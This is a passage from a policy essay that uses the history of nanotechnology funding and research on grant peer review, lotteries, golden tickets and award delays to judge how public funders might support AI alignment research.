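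Drexler replied that an assembler does not need a separate finger for each atom, because it could hold one reactive molecule and press it against the workpiece. Molecular machines in cells, called ribosomes, already build proteins under programmed control. Smalley answered that this kind of chemistry depends on enzymes and water, which would rule out most of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said that mechanical positioning could make them without enzymes or water.

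*Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003, two days before the nanotechnology act became law. The exchange did not settle their disagreement. *The New Atlantis* described the two men as talking past each other, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

In its 2006 review, a National Research Council committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that the feasibility of the proposed machines was hard to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated. Theorists could calculate the machines' error rates, speeds and energy efficiency, but could not predict them with confidence. The committee placed the work outside both conventional science and conventional engineering. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which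 was correct decades before anyone could build one, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

The committee advised researchers to look for directions that biochemists were neglecting, define the basic experimental steps on which the long-term goals depended, and outline proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable straight away. It did not name particular experiments. It thought funding should go to investigators who could "produce experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models". Drexler summarised this as a finding that the research "deserves support". That slightly overstates the committee's position, since it made support conditional on researchers being able to deliver experiments, and many of the necessary tools did not exist yet.

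### Whether federal money reached the idea

Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis around 2009 that no federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the National Research Council wanted.

There was at least one arguable exception. In October 2008, DARPA and a Texas state fund backed a $9.7 million programme led by Zyvex Labs, a Texas company (Nanowerk, *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant to atomically precise manufacturing*, 2008). The consortium planned to start by building atomically precise silicon structures one at a time. Zyvex had been aiming for atomically precise manufacturing since 1997, according to InterNano's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing Consortium*.

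Whether this refutes Keiper depends on how strictly one reads "Drexler's kind". *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials* (Owen, 2019) describes Zyvex's method, which uses current from the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. Other atoms then attach to the bare spots by ordinary chemistry. The operator chooses where the reaction happens but does not push the atoms together, so the method is closer to extremely fine printing than to an assembler.

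A few years later, Keiper's claim was no longer true in any sense. The Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in 2015, with Drexler as a keynote speaker, and invited grant applications in the field in December 2016. Zyvex Labs' *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017) calls this the first time a US agency had explicitly offered money for such work. The department chose five projects, including one at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that aimed at mechanosynthesis, which means building structures by mechanically bringing atoms together or pulling them apart. According to the Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting*, the team planned to fix a highly reactive molecule to a surface, lower a microscope tip to within a few tenths of a nanometre, and let the molecule pull single atoms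 off the tip.

In a separate call for small businesses, *Atomically Precise Manufacturing 2018, Phase I Release II* (2018), the department went further and suggested a five-year goal of a system that carries molecules to a workspace, bonds them at specified positions and repeats the operation until it has made a defect-free product. Such a system is effectively an assembler, and the initiative advertised the call on its website.

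Federal money reached Drexler's idea a decade after the 2006 review, and there was very little of it. The department's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)* (2019) gives a total of $18.2 million in grants, less than a thousandth of what Congress had appropriated for nanotechnology by 2015. Of the five projects, only UCLA's clearly attempted mechanosynthesis. Zyvex received $1.5 million from the department for placing single atoms in silicon, and *A Platform Technology for High Throughput Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Moheimani, 2019) describes a $2.4 million federal contribution to faster microscope technology at the University of Texas at Dallas.

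It also depended heavily on one official. Zyvex thanked David Forrest, a manager at the department, for having "worked passionately and tirelessly" to make the case. According to the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, Forrest was a longtime member and had known Drexler since they were students at MIT. A sympathetic insider can evidently open a public programme to unconventional research, but the official still has to justify the work by the agency's mission, which in this case was saving energy in manufacturing.

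Tina Kaarsberg, another manager there, described the results in a 2021 talk. By then funding had peaked, and the department was putting new grants into precision methods for energy-efficient microelectronics. Kaarsberg's managers had "the hardest time understanding" why a project on DNA structures belonged in their office, according to the summary of *AMO’s Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*. The funding could shift without anyone rejecting Drexler's idea, because microelectronics was easier to defend, as cars and power grids were at NSF.

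### Whether the idea was feasible

Recent experiments make it harder to explain the lack of public money by saying that experts correctly judged the idea impossible, at least where the basic chemistry is concerned. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has carried out mechanosynthesis repeatedly, with an arrangement much like the one UCLA proposed. The team fixes tall molecules to a silicon surface as tools and lowers a flat silicon chip towards them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team removed a chosen hydrogen atom from the chip in 27 of 28 trials, with the voltage at zero so that mechanical movement alone drove the reaction.

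Adding atoms is harder. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon chip to create a reactive site. They lowered the site onto a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each attempt. The carbon bonded to the silicon and broke from the tool when they pulled the chip away. They placed the pair where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts. They then placed a second pair beside the first and lengthened both into four-atom chains. These later steps succeeded 84% to 97% of the time.

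Smalley's worry about sticky fingers was reasonable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and many of the other attempts tore a silicon atom off the chip instead. But the chemists could control the problem. They swapped one germanium atom in the tool for carbon and changed its legs, and the new tool removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts. The team also needed only one "finger" per reaction, as Drexler had said.

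None of these experiments comes close to a factory. Cowie and colleagues worked at four degrees above absolute zero, and their largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. They would complete their eight-atom pattern about 70% of the time if its four steps are independent. Even if each step succeeded 97% of the time, a 100-step structure would be flawless about one time in twenty without error correction. The National Research Council's doubts about speed, errors and cost are still fair, but the claim that nobody could do this kind of chemistry at all was wrong.

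The Canadian government and the company's owner, the Canadian Bank Note Company, helped to pay for it. The researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two veteran advocates of Drexler's approach. So the best results so far in this supposedly starved line of research came partly from public money, in a country where a private company was willing to share the cost. Kaarsberg also reported that a Canadian banknote company had bought the UCLA team's partner. The purchase delayed the American project, but it suggests that some of the expertise moved to Canada.

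### Why the field stayed small

Nanotechnology attracted little scientific interest in the 14 years between the publication of *Engines of Creation* and the start of the initiative, so the initiative can't explain the lack of interest in that period. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for other causes on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its AI grants.

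Muehlhauser found that Drexler's field made two of the same mistakes as cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Advocates in both fields went to the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who for Drexler's followers were chemists. The established scientists resented the publicity, wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money, and worked to keep the newcomers out. Cryonics also stayed small, even though no national initiative took over its name. This suggests that the conflict with established scientists, or the doubtful feasibility of both ideas, could have been enough to keep Drexler's field small without any public programme.

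Muehlhauser is very unsure about this account. The nanotechnology case was one of the quicker investigations, and it wrongly credits President Bush with creating the initiative in 2003. The explanations also overlap, since a chemist could cite doubtful feasibility as a reason for hostility, and a trade group could use the chemists' hostility to argue for removing a study from a law.

Private backers also built much less in Drexler's field than in bioethics, Muehlhauser's best-researched case. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders put roughly $10–20 million into bioethics, which paid for research centres, fellowships and a leading journal. One centre had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts on medical ethics, bioethicists were the obvious people to ask. Some of the early money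 came from the government's National Endowment for the Humanities, so bioethics is not evidence that governments must stay away at first. Drexler's field had donors who kept it alive, but far fewer trained researchers whom the government could consult in 2000.

Any harm to Drexler's idea has to be set against everything else the initiative paid for. The Congressional Research Service lists faster processors, denser memory, lighter car parts and antibiotic bandages among the products of nanotechnology, and cites an estimate that products containing it brought in $731 billion worldwide in 2012. That figure greatly overstates what the American programme achieved, because it counts the whole value of each product and covers many countries. The Service also calls most of the products incremental. Still, it would be strange to call the programme a failure because it did not build assemblers. Mainstream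 research helped Drexler's successors as well. The Canadian team prepares its building sites with the hydrogen-removal technique that surface scientists developed in the 1990s.

### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Drexler's line of research never moved from private to public funding. It had no public grants to depend on, and private donors kept supporting it after 2000. The case is therefore poor evidence about what happens when private donors leave and a government takes over. It is better evidence of dilution, in which a government can spend billions under a field's name while almost none of the money reaches the original problem. Companies that profit from the broader meaning of the name may then lobby to keep it. AI companies have already helped choose the research challenges for AI Forge.

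Most alignment research is in a stronger position than Drexler's research was. It has far more private money. Alignment researchers can also train a small model to misbehave and study it next week, whereas mechanosynthesis researchers had to wait for custom molecules and silicon chips. Researchers who can run experiments can meet the condition the National Research Council set in 2006.

Agent foundations looks much more like Drexler's field at that time, with careful theory and few demonstrations. The Department of Energy officials who wrote a 2018 funding call were unusually friendly to Drexler's goal, but they still warned applicants that theoretical studies alone would not qualify. A similar rule in an alignment programme would exclude most of agent foundations, even if its officials were sympathetic.

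Delay might also do more harm in AI safety than it did in nanotechnology. Twenty years passed between the 2006 review and the first carbon structures from Ottawa, and the wait did little harm beyond the lost benefits. Alignment researchers may need their answers before companies build systems that people can't correct. That is a reason to keep private money in slow theoretical research, but equally a reason to want public money early if private donors can't fund everything.

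The quarrel with the chemists may be the most practical warning. Public funders recruit reviewers from established neighbouring fields, so machine learning researchers would score alignment proposals. Some alignment researchers have spent years telling them that they are working on the wrong problem.

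## Whether peer review rejects unusual proposals

A proposal can lose a grant competition even though most of its reviewers preferred it to the winner. Suppose three reviewers score two projects from 1 to 5. All three give a familiar project a 4, while an unusual project gets two 5s and a 1. The familiar project wins with an average of 4 to 3.67, although two of the three reviewers preferred the unusual one.

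The strange project would win if the panel took a vote or ranked projects by their median score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, report that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks. When they asked active biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different patterns of scores, the researchers did not go by the average alone.

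The reviewer who gave the 1 may be right, perhaps because only they checked the mathematics. NSF's programme officers can recommend a proposal despite a low average score, but they have to justify the exception to a superior, and following the scores is easier to defend.

Reviewers and funders can also want different things. Suppose the familiar project has a 90% chance of a result worth 5, and the strange one has a 10% chance of a result worth 100. A funder that backs 20 strange projects can expect two successes worth 200 in total, compared with 90 from 20 familiar ones. A reviewer who is asked whether the strange project will work should still say it probably won't. The funder must also accept about 18 failures in a typical round, and a 12% chance that all 20 fail.

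The calculation is very sensitive to the 10% estimate. If the true chance is 4%, the strange project is worth only 4 and the familiar one is the better choice. In an immature research line, nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 4% chance, so the calculation is a reason to fund some long shots but doesn't help funders choose which ones.

### Studies of novelty and risk

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on novelty. A US medical school was offering grants for research on hormone-related disease, and the team recruited 142 of its researchers to score 150 short proposals. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the applicants' names. A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together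 in the medical literature.

Scores rose with novelty at the low end, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. In a linear fit, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale. That estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the team had full background data only on applicants from the school's own university. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been worse. The team tried to control for quality but could not rule this out.

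The random assignment does firmly support the conclusion that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The nearest proposals scored about one point lower than the farthest. The team attributes this to specialists noticing more flaws. The finding counts against trying to fix bad reviews of unusual work by choosing reviewers who know the subject better.

Reviewers also influence one another. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, 2022) describes two field experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 medical research projects. After reviewers scored a project, the researchers showed them other scores, randomly set higher or lower than their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut theirs by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. So when a panel discusses a project with two 5s and a 1, the 1 will probably influence the other reviewers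 more than either 5 will.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) is the largest study of risk. It covers 103,164 grant periods at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015, and compares how often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants and the safest tenth, using four measures of risk. The renewal rate was 24% lower for research that disrupted earlier work, 21% lower for research with extreme results (big hits or flops), 15% lower for scientists who had changed direction, and about 10% lower for scientists whose topics stood apart from their field.

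These measures come from the papers that each grant had already produced, so a panel that refused a renewal may have been reacting to a real failure. Some penalty for failure is reasonable. But among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones were later cited more often in patents, which suggests that panels had held them to a higher standard than necessary.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novel research was more likely to win renewal. They distinguish novelty from risk, since a scientist can apply a reliable method to a new question, or try something old that rarely works. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) found no penalty for novelty at 49 scientific journals either. Among roughly 27,000 manuscripts, those that cited unusual combinations of earlier work were, if anything, more likely to be accepted. But journal referees have an easier job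 than grant reviewers because they can see the results.

Reputation seems to matter too. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes one study that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council, and another that found competitively funded projects more novel than average, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, competitive funding was associated with less novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise found that inexperienced investigators were penalized more heavily for risk.

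Some unusual proposals are lost before a reviewer sees them. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private fund, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Some said they would test hypotheses that others expected to fail. Such claims are easy to make in a survey, but studies of review panels would not include any proposals these scientists held back.

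Overall, the evidence for a penalty on risk is better than the evidence for a penalty on novelty. Immature research lines usually involve both.

### How much depends on which reviewers a proposal gets

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the NIH review process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. The outcome depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Slides from a 2017 presentation at NIH give the team's figures on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

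The experiment makes peer review look worse than it is. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded all of the applications, some at the first attempt and the rest after revision. Reviewers who disagree about how to rank strong applications might still agree about which weak ones to reject. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found this pattern at another funder, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund a weaker application 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Expertise made hardly any difference.

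Studies of ordinary competitions also find more agreement than Pier and colleagues did. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement in a European Union fellowship scheme. NSF did worse: *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a range of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine NSF programmes. (The studies calculate agreement differently, so only large gaps between them mean much.)

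Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the source of the disagreement. Habitually harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3% of it. Most of the rest was specific to the application or unexplained by the model. The team expects clearer criteria to help a little, but a funder would find them hard to write for an immature research line.

### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), studied about 130,000 NIH-funded grants. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, they found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. This is good evidence that review panels have some ability to predict how productive a grant will be.

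Reviewers may be worse at predicting productivity among the top-scoring proposals, where funding is decided. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%. Within that group, scores barely separated productive grants from unproductive ones. In a random pair with one of each, the productive grant had the better score about 54% of the time. NIH usually draws its funding line between the top 10% and the top 20%, so close decisions there are not much better than guesses.

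Both analyses cover only funded proposals. If a panel wrongly rejected an unusual proposal, there are no results to count. In 2009, however, US stimulus money let NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected. These received about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects that had qualified for funding normally, though the comparison was too imprecise to show that the groups were equal.

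*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) found a better way around the problem, which is to accept more of the submissions that just missed the cutoff. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, publishes the scores of papers it rejects, and researchers often publish those papers elsewhere. Wang collected 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and examined which ones later did well. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year in order of average score, the extra papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn at random from the rejections. Average scores therefore help identify stronger papers even among those rejected.

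The ICLR evidence is the most relevant to AI research, because NSF would ask the same people to review alignment proposals. But those reviewers were judging finished papers, and citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI systems safer.

### Longer and more flexible funding

A funder can also encourage risky research through how it treats scientists after the award. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared NIH grants with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation. During the study period, the institute supported scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first renewal. A standard NIH grant was shorter and paid for a specific project.

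The economists compared 73 of the institute's investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The institute's investigators went on to publish nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The institute chose its investigators for their promise and may have seen something in them that matching on past achievement didn't capture. It also gave them several advantages at once, so the study can't separate the value of more time from that of more freedom. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that the result doesn't show that NIH reviewers penalize risk. It does suggest that a public funder could get more ambitious work without changing its review panels. NSF took a step in this direction in August 2026, when it opened calls worth $1.5 billion in which it encourages researchers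 to request up to five years of support where the science justifies it.

### Reviewing alignment proposals

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on alignment proposals, so any claim about how a panel would treat them is an inference from other sciences, mostly medicine.

If the results of Boudreau and colleagues carry over, machine learning researchers should be more lenient than specialists towards agent foundations proposals, because they work at some distance from the field. But the work is also very novel by their standards, which should lower its scores, and in the medical experiment the effect of novelty was larger. The outsiders in that experiment also did not object to research on hormones, whereas a machine learning researcher may think that the whole problem of misaligned goals is mistaken, and removing names from a proposal does not hide its subject.

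Empirical alignment research seems much less likely to be rejected for being unusual. Langosco's experiment with the misplaced coin and Greenblatt's paper on AI control both passed peer review at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences. The number of similar papers ICML rejected is unknown, but its reviewers were evidently willing to accept the premise when they had an experiment to check.

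NSF could ask alignment researchers to review proposals, but it would quickly run into conflicts of interest. It normally disqualifies anyone who has written a paper with the applicant in the past four years or who works at the same institution. In a hypothetical case, 40 people in the world can follow a proposal about reasoning under logical uncertainty. If ten have written papers with the applicants, ten more work at their institutions and five are applying in the same round, only 15 are left, and some of them will be too busy. According to FASEB, NSF officials already report trouble finding reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies, and plan to start their reforms by revising the conflict rules.

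Looser rules would have a drawback. Danielle Li, in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), found that members of NIH panels favoured applications related to their own work but also judged them more accurately, and that the gain in accuracy slightly outweighed the bias. The favouritism appears to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, whose specialists were harsher, possibly because the NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and met in person, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone and blind. In a field as small as agent foundations, a reviewer could probably guess who the applicant was, so the NIH result may be the better guide.

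Specialists might disagree with each other too. Hesselberg and colleagues found slightly more disagreement when funders picked reviewers for their knowledge of the subject than when they used general panel members. Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches have any chance of working, so a panel of them could easily give the same proposal two 5s and a 1.

The need for preliminary data is another obstacle. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni write in an essay for Brookings (2023) that some scientists blame NIH's caution on its emphasis on early findings that show a project is feasible. The same emphasis would hurt some alignment researchers more than others. Someone who wants to test a monitor on a model trained to misbehave can often get first results in weeks, with a small private grant or none. Someone in agent foundations usually has only theorems to show, and reviewers may not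 count those as evidence of feasibility.

NSF's criteria cause similar trouble. The agency's guide for applicants has long told reviewers to ask whether a plan includes "a mechanism to assess success". That is a fair question about a medical trial or a robot, but in an immature research line, working out how to assess success is part of the project. A reviewer who follows the instructions should therefore mark such a proposal down.

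So peer review is a stronger reason to delay handing agent foundations to public funders than to delay handing over alignment research as a whole. Having private donors pay for the first results, as is usual, would help only if the research can produce results that an outsider recognises.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove weak proposals, and the funder then draws winners at random from some or all of the rest. The main argument for it is that review scores near the funding line are noisy. Wang reports that Nicholas Graves and colleagues resampled the scores of 2,705 Australian applications and found that 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Only 9% of all the applications would have won every time.

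Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. It funds the top five outright and draws 15 more by lottery from the next 30. A strange proposal ranked 34th, which would get nothing if the funder simply took the top 20, now has an even chance. One ranked 40th still gets nothing. A lottery therefore helps unusual proposals only if reviewers consider them good enough to enter it. A panel of sceptical machine learning researchers might well consider agent foundations proposals unsound and exclude them.

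The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a ballot after peer review in one of its schemes, and applicants favoured randomisation by about two to one. Surveys elsewhere found that scientists dislike pure lotteries but accept them once reviewers have screened the proposals. These findings show that researchers will accept a lottery, but not that lotteries lead to better or more unusual science. That would be easy to test, because the winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck.

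### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017. The published study of the programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk, so it can't show whether the tickets led to better projects.

In four sections of a Swiss competition, 53 of the 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who had voted above the funding line.

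Supporters of the tickets argue that a single enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the average score doesn't reflect. To test this argument, Wang ranked the papers ICLR had rejected in several ways, took enough from the top of each ranking to increase acceptances by 10%, and compared their later citations with those of a random draw.

| How the extra papers are chosen | Gain over a random draw, in percentile points | 95% interval |
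|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers that only one reviewer was enthusiastic about did no better than chance. A funder with money for a few more projects would apparently do better to choose the next ones on the list than those with a single enthusiastic reviewer.

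Wang acknowledges several limits. Nobody in the data used a real golden ticket, and a reviewer with only one might choose better than the scores suggest. Wang could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. The comparison also uses average citations, but supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare breakthrough, which might barely change an average.

Ranking by lone enthusiasts also misses the project with two 5s and a 1, which has a lone critic. Wang identified lone enthusiasts by the gap between the highest score and the next highest, which is zero for that project. Ranking papers by overall disagreement, which picks up both lone critics and lone enthusiasts, beat ranking by lone enthusiasts by three points. This hints that overruling a single harsh review may be worthwhile more often than following a single glowing one, but Wang did not test lone critics separately,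 and neither ranking clearly beat the random draw.

Earlier studies differ on whether work that divides reviewers is later cited more. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical projects and found no link, according to Wang. A study of ICLR submissions found a positive link, even among rejected papers. At ARPA-E, the US agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves and favour those that divide reviewers. Their choices have shown no significant loss in short-term performance.

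A golden ticket can help an immature line of research only if at least one reviewer is sympathetic to it. When NSF collects only two reviews, finding such a reviewer depends heavily on whom the programme officer invites. An officer who knows the field well enough to find an enthusiast could probably make the case for the proposal without a ticket.

NSF's CREATIV grants let officials award up to $1 million over five years without external review, according to Grant, in *NSF Sans Peer Review*, but applicants first needed written approval from at least two programme managers. Hostile outside reviewers therefore couldn't block a proposal, but it could go ahead only if the applicant found two managers willing to support it.

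### NSF's Office of Metascience

NSF now plans to test several of these ideas. In a memo of September 2026, its acting head, Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, promised to experiment with golden tickets, new measures of novelty and distributed review, in which applicants typically score one another's proposals. The memo cites Azoulay and Greenblatt on the treatment of risky projects. On 8 October NSF announced that it was establishing an Office of Metascience as a testbed for new ways of reviewing and funding research. (Metascience is the study of how science itself works.)

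Distributed review could be particularly useful in a small field, since every applicant becomes a reviewer. But the applicants would also be competing for the same money, so NSF would need to stop them from marking each other down.

The office has no results yet, and in October NSF had not yet advertised for someone to run it. NSF promises on its web page, *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)*, to publish the experiments and their findings. Some researchers doubt that the office will be independent enough to learn anything unwelcome. Mary Feeney, who once ran NSF's programme on the science of science, told Zhang (2026, *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*) that the office had to be "independent and trusted".

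Trials are the right approach, and Azoulay had already proposed four randomised trials of NIH's review process in an essay for Brookings (2023). But the office will need a way to tell whether a new procedure worked. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, argues that most proposed reforms of NSF cannot currently be judged because scientists have no widely accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. That problem is worse in the immature lines of alignment research.

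Alignment research also receives too few grants for a trial of its own. NSF expected to make about 20 awards across both rounds of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If it chose 20 projects by golden ticket and 20 by average score, and citations varied as much as they do at ICLR, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 16 percentile points. The largest gain in Wang's comparison was less than half that. NSF would have to pool alignment proposals with those from other fields, and the result would apply to alignment only to the extent that alignment proposals resemble the others.

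## Delay, paperwork and plans that go out of date

Even when reviewers choose well, the money can arrive after the plan has gone out of date. Suppose that in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, a researcher sent NSF a proposal to study how well people can supervise AI agents. With an average wait, NSF would have replied around the end of February 2026. By then METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had published results for eight newer models, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researcher could easily switch to a newer model, but the plan would be out of date if the newer models no longer made the mistakes the project set out to study.

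### From the idea to the first day of work

Researchers may first have to wait for a call for proposals. Many of NSF's standing programmes accept proposals all year, but a special programme opens only when officials decide to run one. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, one such programme, had its last deadline in January 2024, so anyone who thought of a suitable project that spring was too late to apply.

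Funders also delay calls for applications. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruption to US research grants, reports that NSF issued a call for graduate fellowships nearly two months late and excluded second-year students after telling them they could apply. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, changed its funding model in early 2026. According to the University of Cambridge, UKRI's engineering council postponed one scheme by about eight weeks, and its medical council paused several kinds of grant, including awards for new investigators.

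NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* puts the average wait for a decision on a submitted proposal at 5.6 to 5.9 months in each financial year from 2021 to 2024, and at 6.5 months in 2025. The British figures in the table come from UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026). Under the founding regulation of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, officials have five months from the deadline to announce results and eight months to sign grants, with exceptions for complex projects.

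| Funder | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Average from complete proposal to decision, 2025 | 6.5 months |
| UKRI, topics chosen by applicants | Median decision time, 2025–26 | 194.5 days (6.4 months) |
| UKRI, topics chosen by UKRI | Median decision time, 2025–26 | 127 days (4.2 months) |
| Horizon Europe | Legal limit from deadline to signed grant | 8 months |

The European limit includes time for the contract, while the American and British figures cover only the time to a decision. UKRI's figure is a median, so half of its applicants wait longer.

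NSF wants to get its average back down to six months. It will have to do so with a reduced staff that it can't rebuild quickly, since hiring an employee took 123 days on average in 2025. UKRI is more ambitious and aims for medians of 90 and 60 days by 2031.

After the decision, the university has to accept the contract and set up the project, which can easily bring the total to seven months. Then it has to hire people. Universities usually admit doctoral students once a year, so an award that arrives in October may not pay for a student until the following autumn. A group that already has staff can start at once.

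### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure is the human's working time, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, which it adopted in January 2026, the rate for models released since 2023 was about once every four months. A simple formula turns either rate into a measure of how far AI moves while a project is under way:

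doublings = (months from plan to result) / (months per doubling)

Three doublings multiply the task length by eight. The table compares a slow route (a 7-month award process and a 24-month project) with a fast one (2 months and 6 months).

| Route | Total | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 31 months | 7.75 doublings, tasks 215 times as long | 4.4 doublings, tasks 22 times as long |
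| Fast | 8 months | 2 doublings, tasks 4 times as long | 1.1 doublings, tasks 2.2 times as long |

Most of the difference between the two routes has little to do with public funding. At the four-month rate, they are 5.75 doublings apart, and the longer project accounts for 4.5 of these and the slower award for 1.25. If a private donor took two months to approve the same two-year project, there would still be 6.5 doublings before it ended. Researchers can also publish as they go. A first paper six months into the publicly funded project would appear after 3.25 doublings.

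The time it takes to award a grant will matter more if AI tools speed up the research. If they cut the 24-month project to six months and the award still took seven, researchers would spend more than half the total time waiting for money.

The calculation depends on a doubling time that is getting harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast but had become harder to measure.

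The past trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time would put the slow route between 7.0 and 8.6 doublings. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would not affect the formula if it were the same for old and new models.

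More seriously, some doublings are bigger steps than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of doublings gives only a rough idea of how different later models will be.

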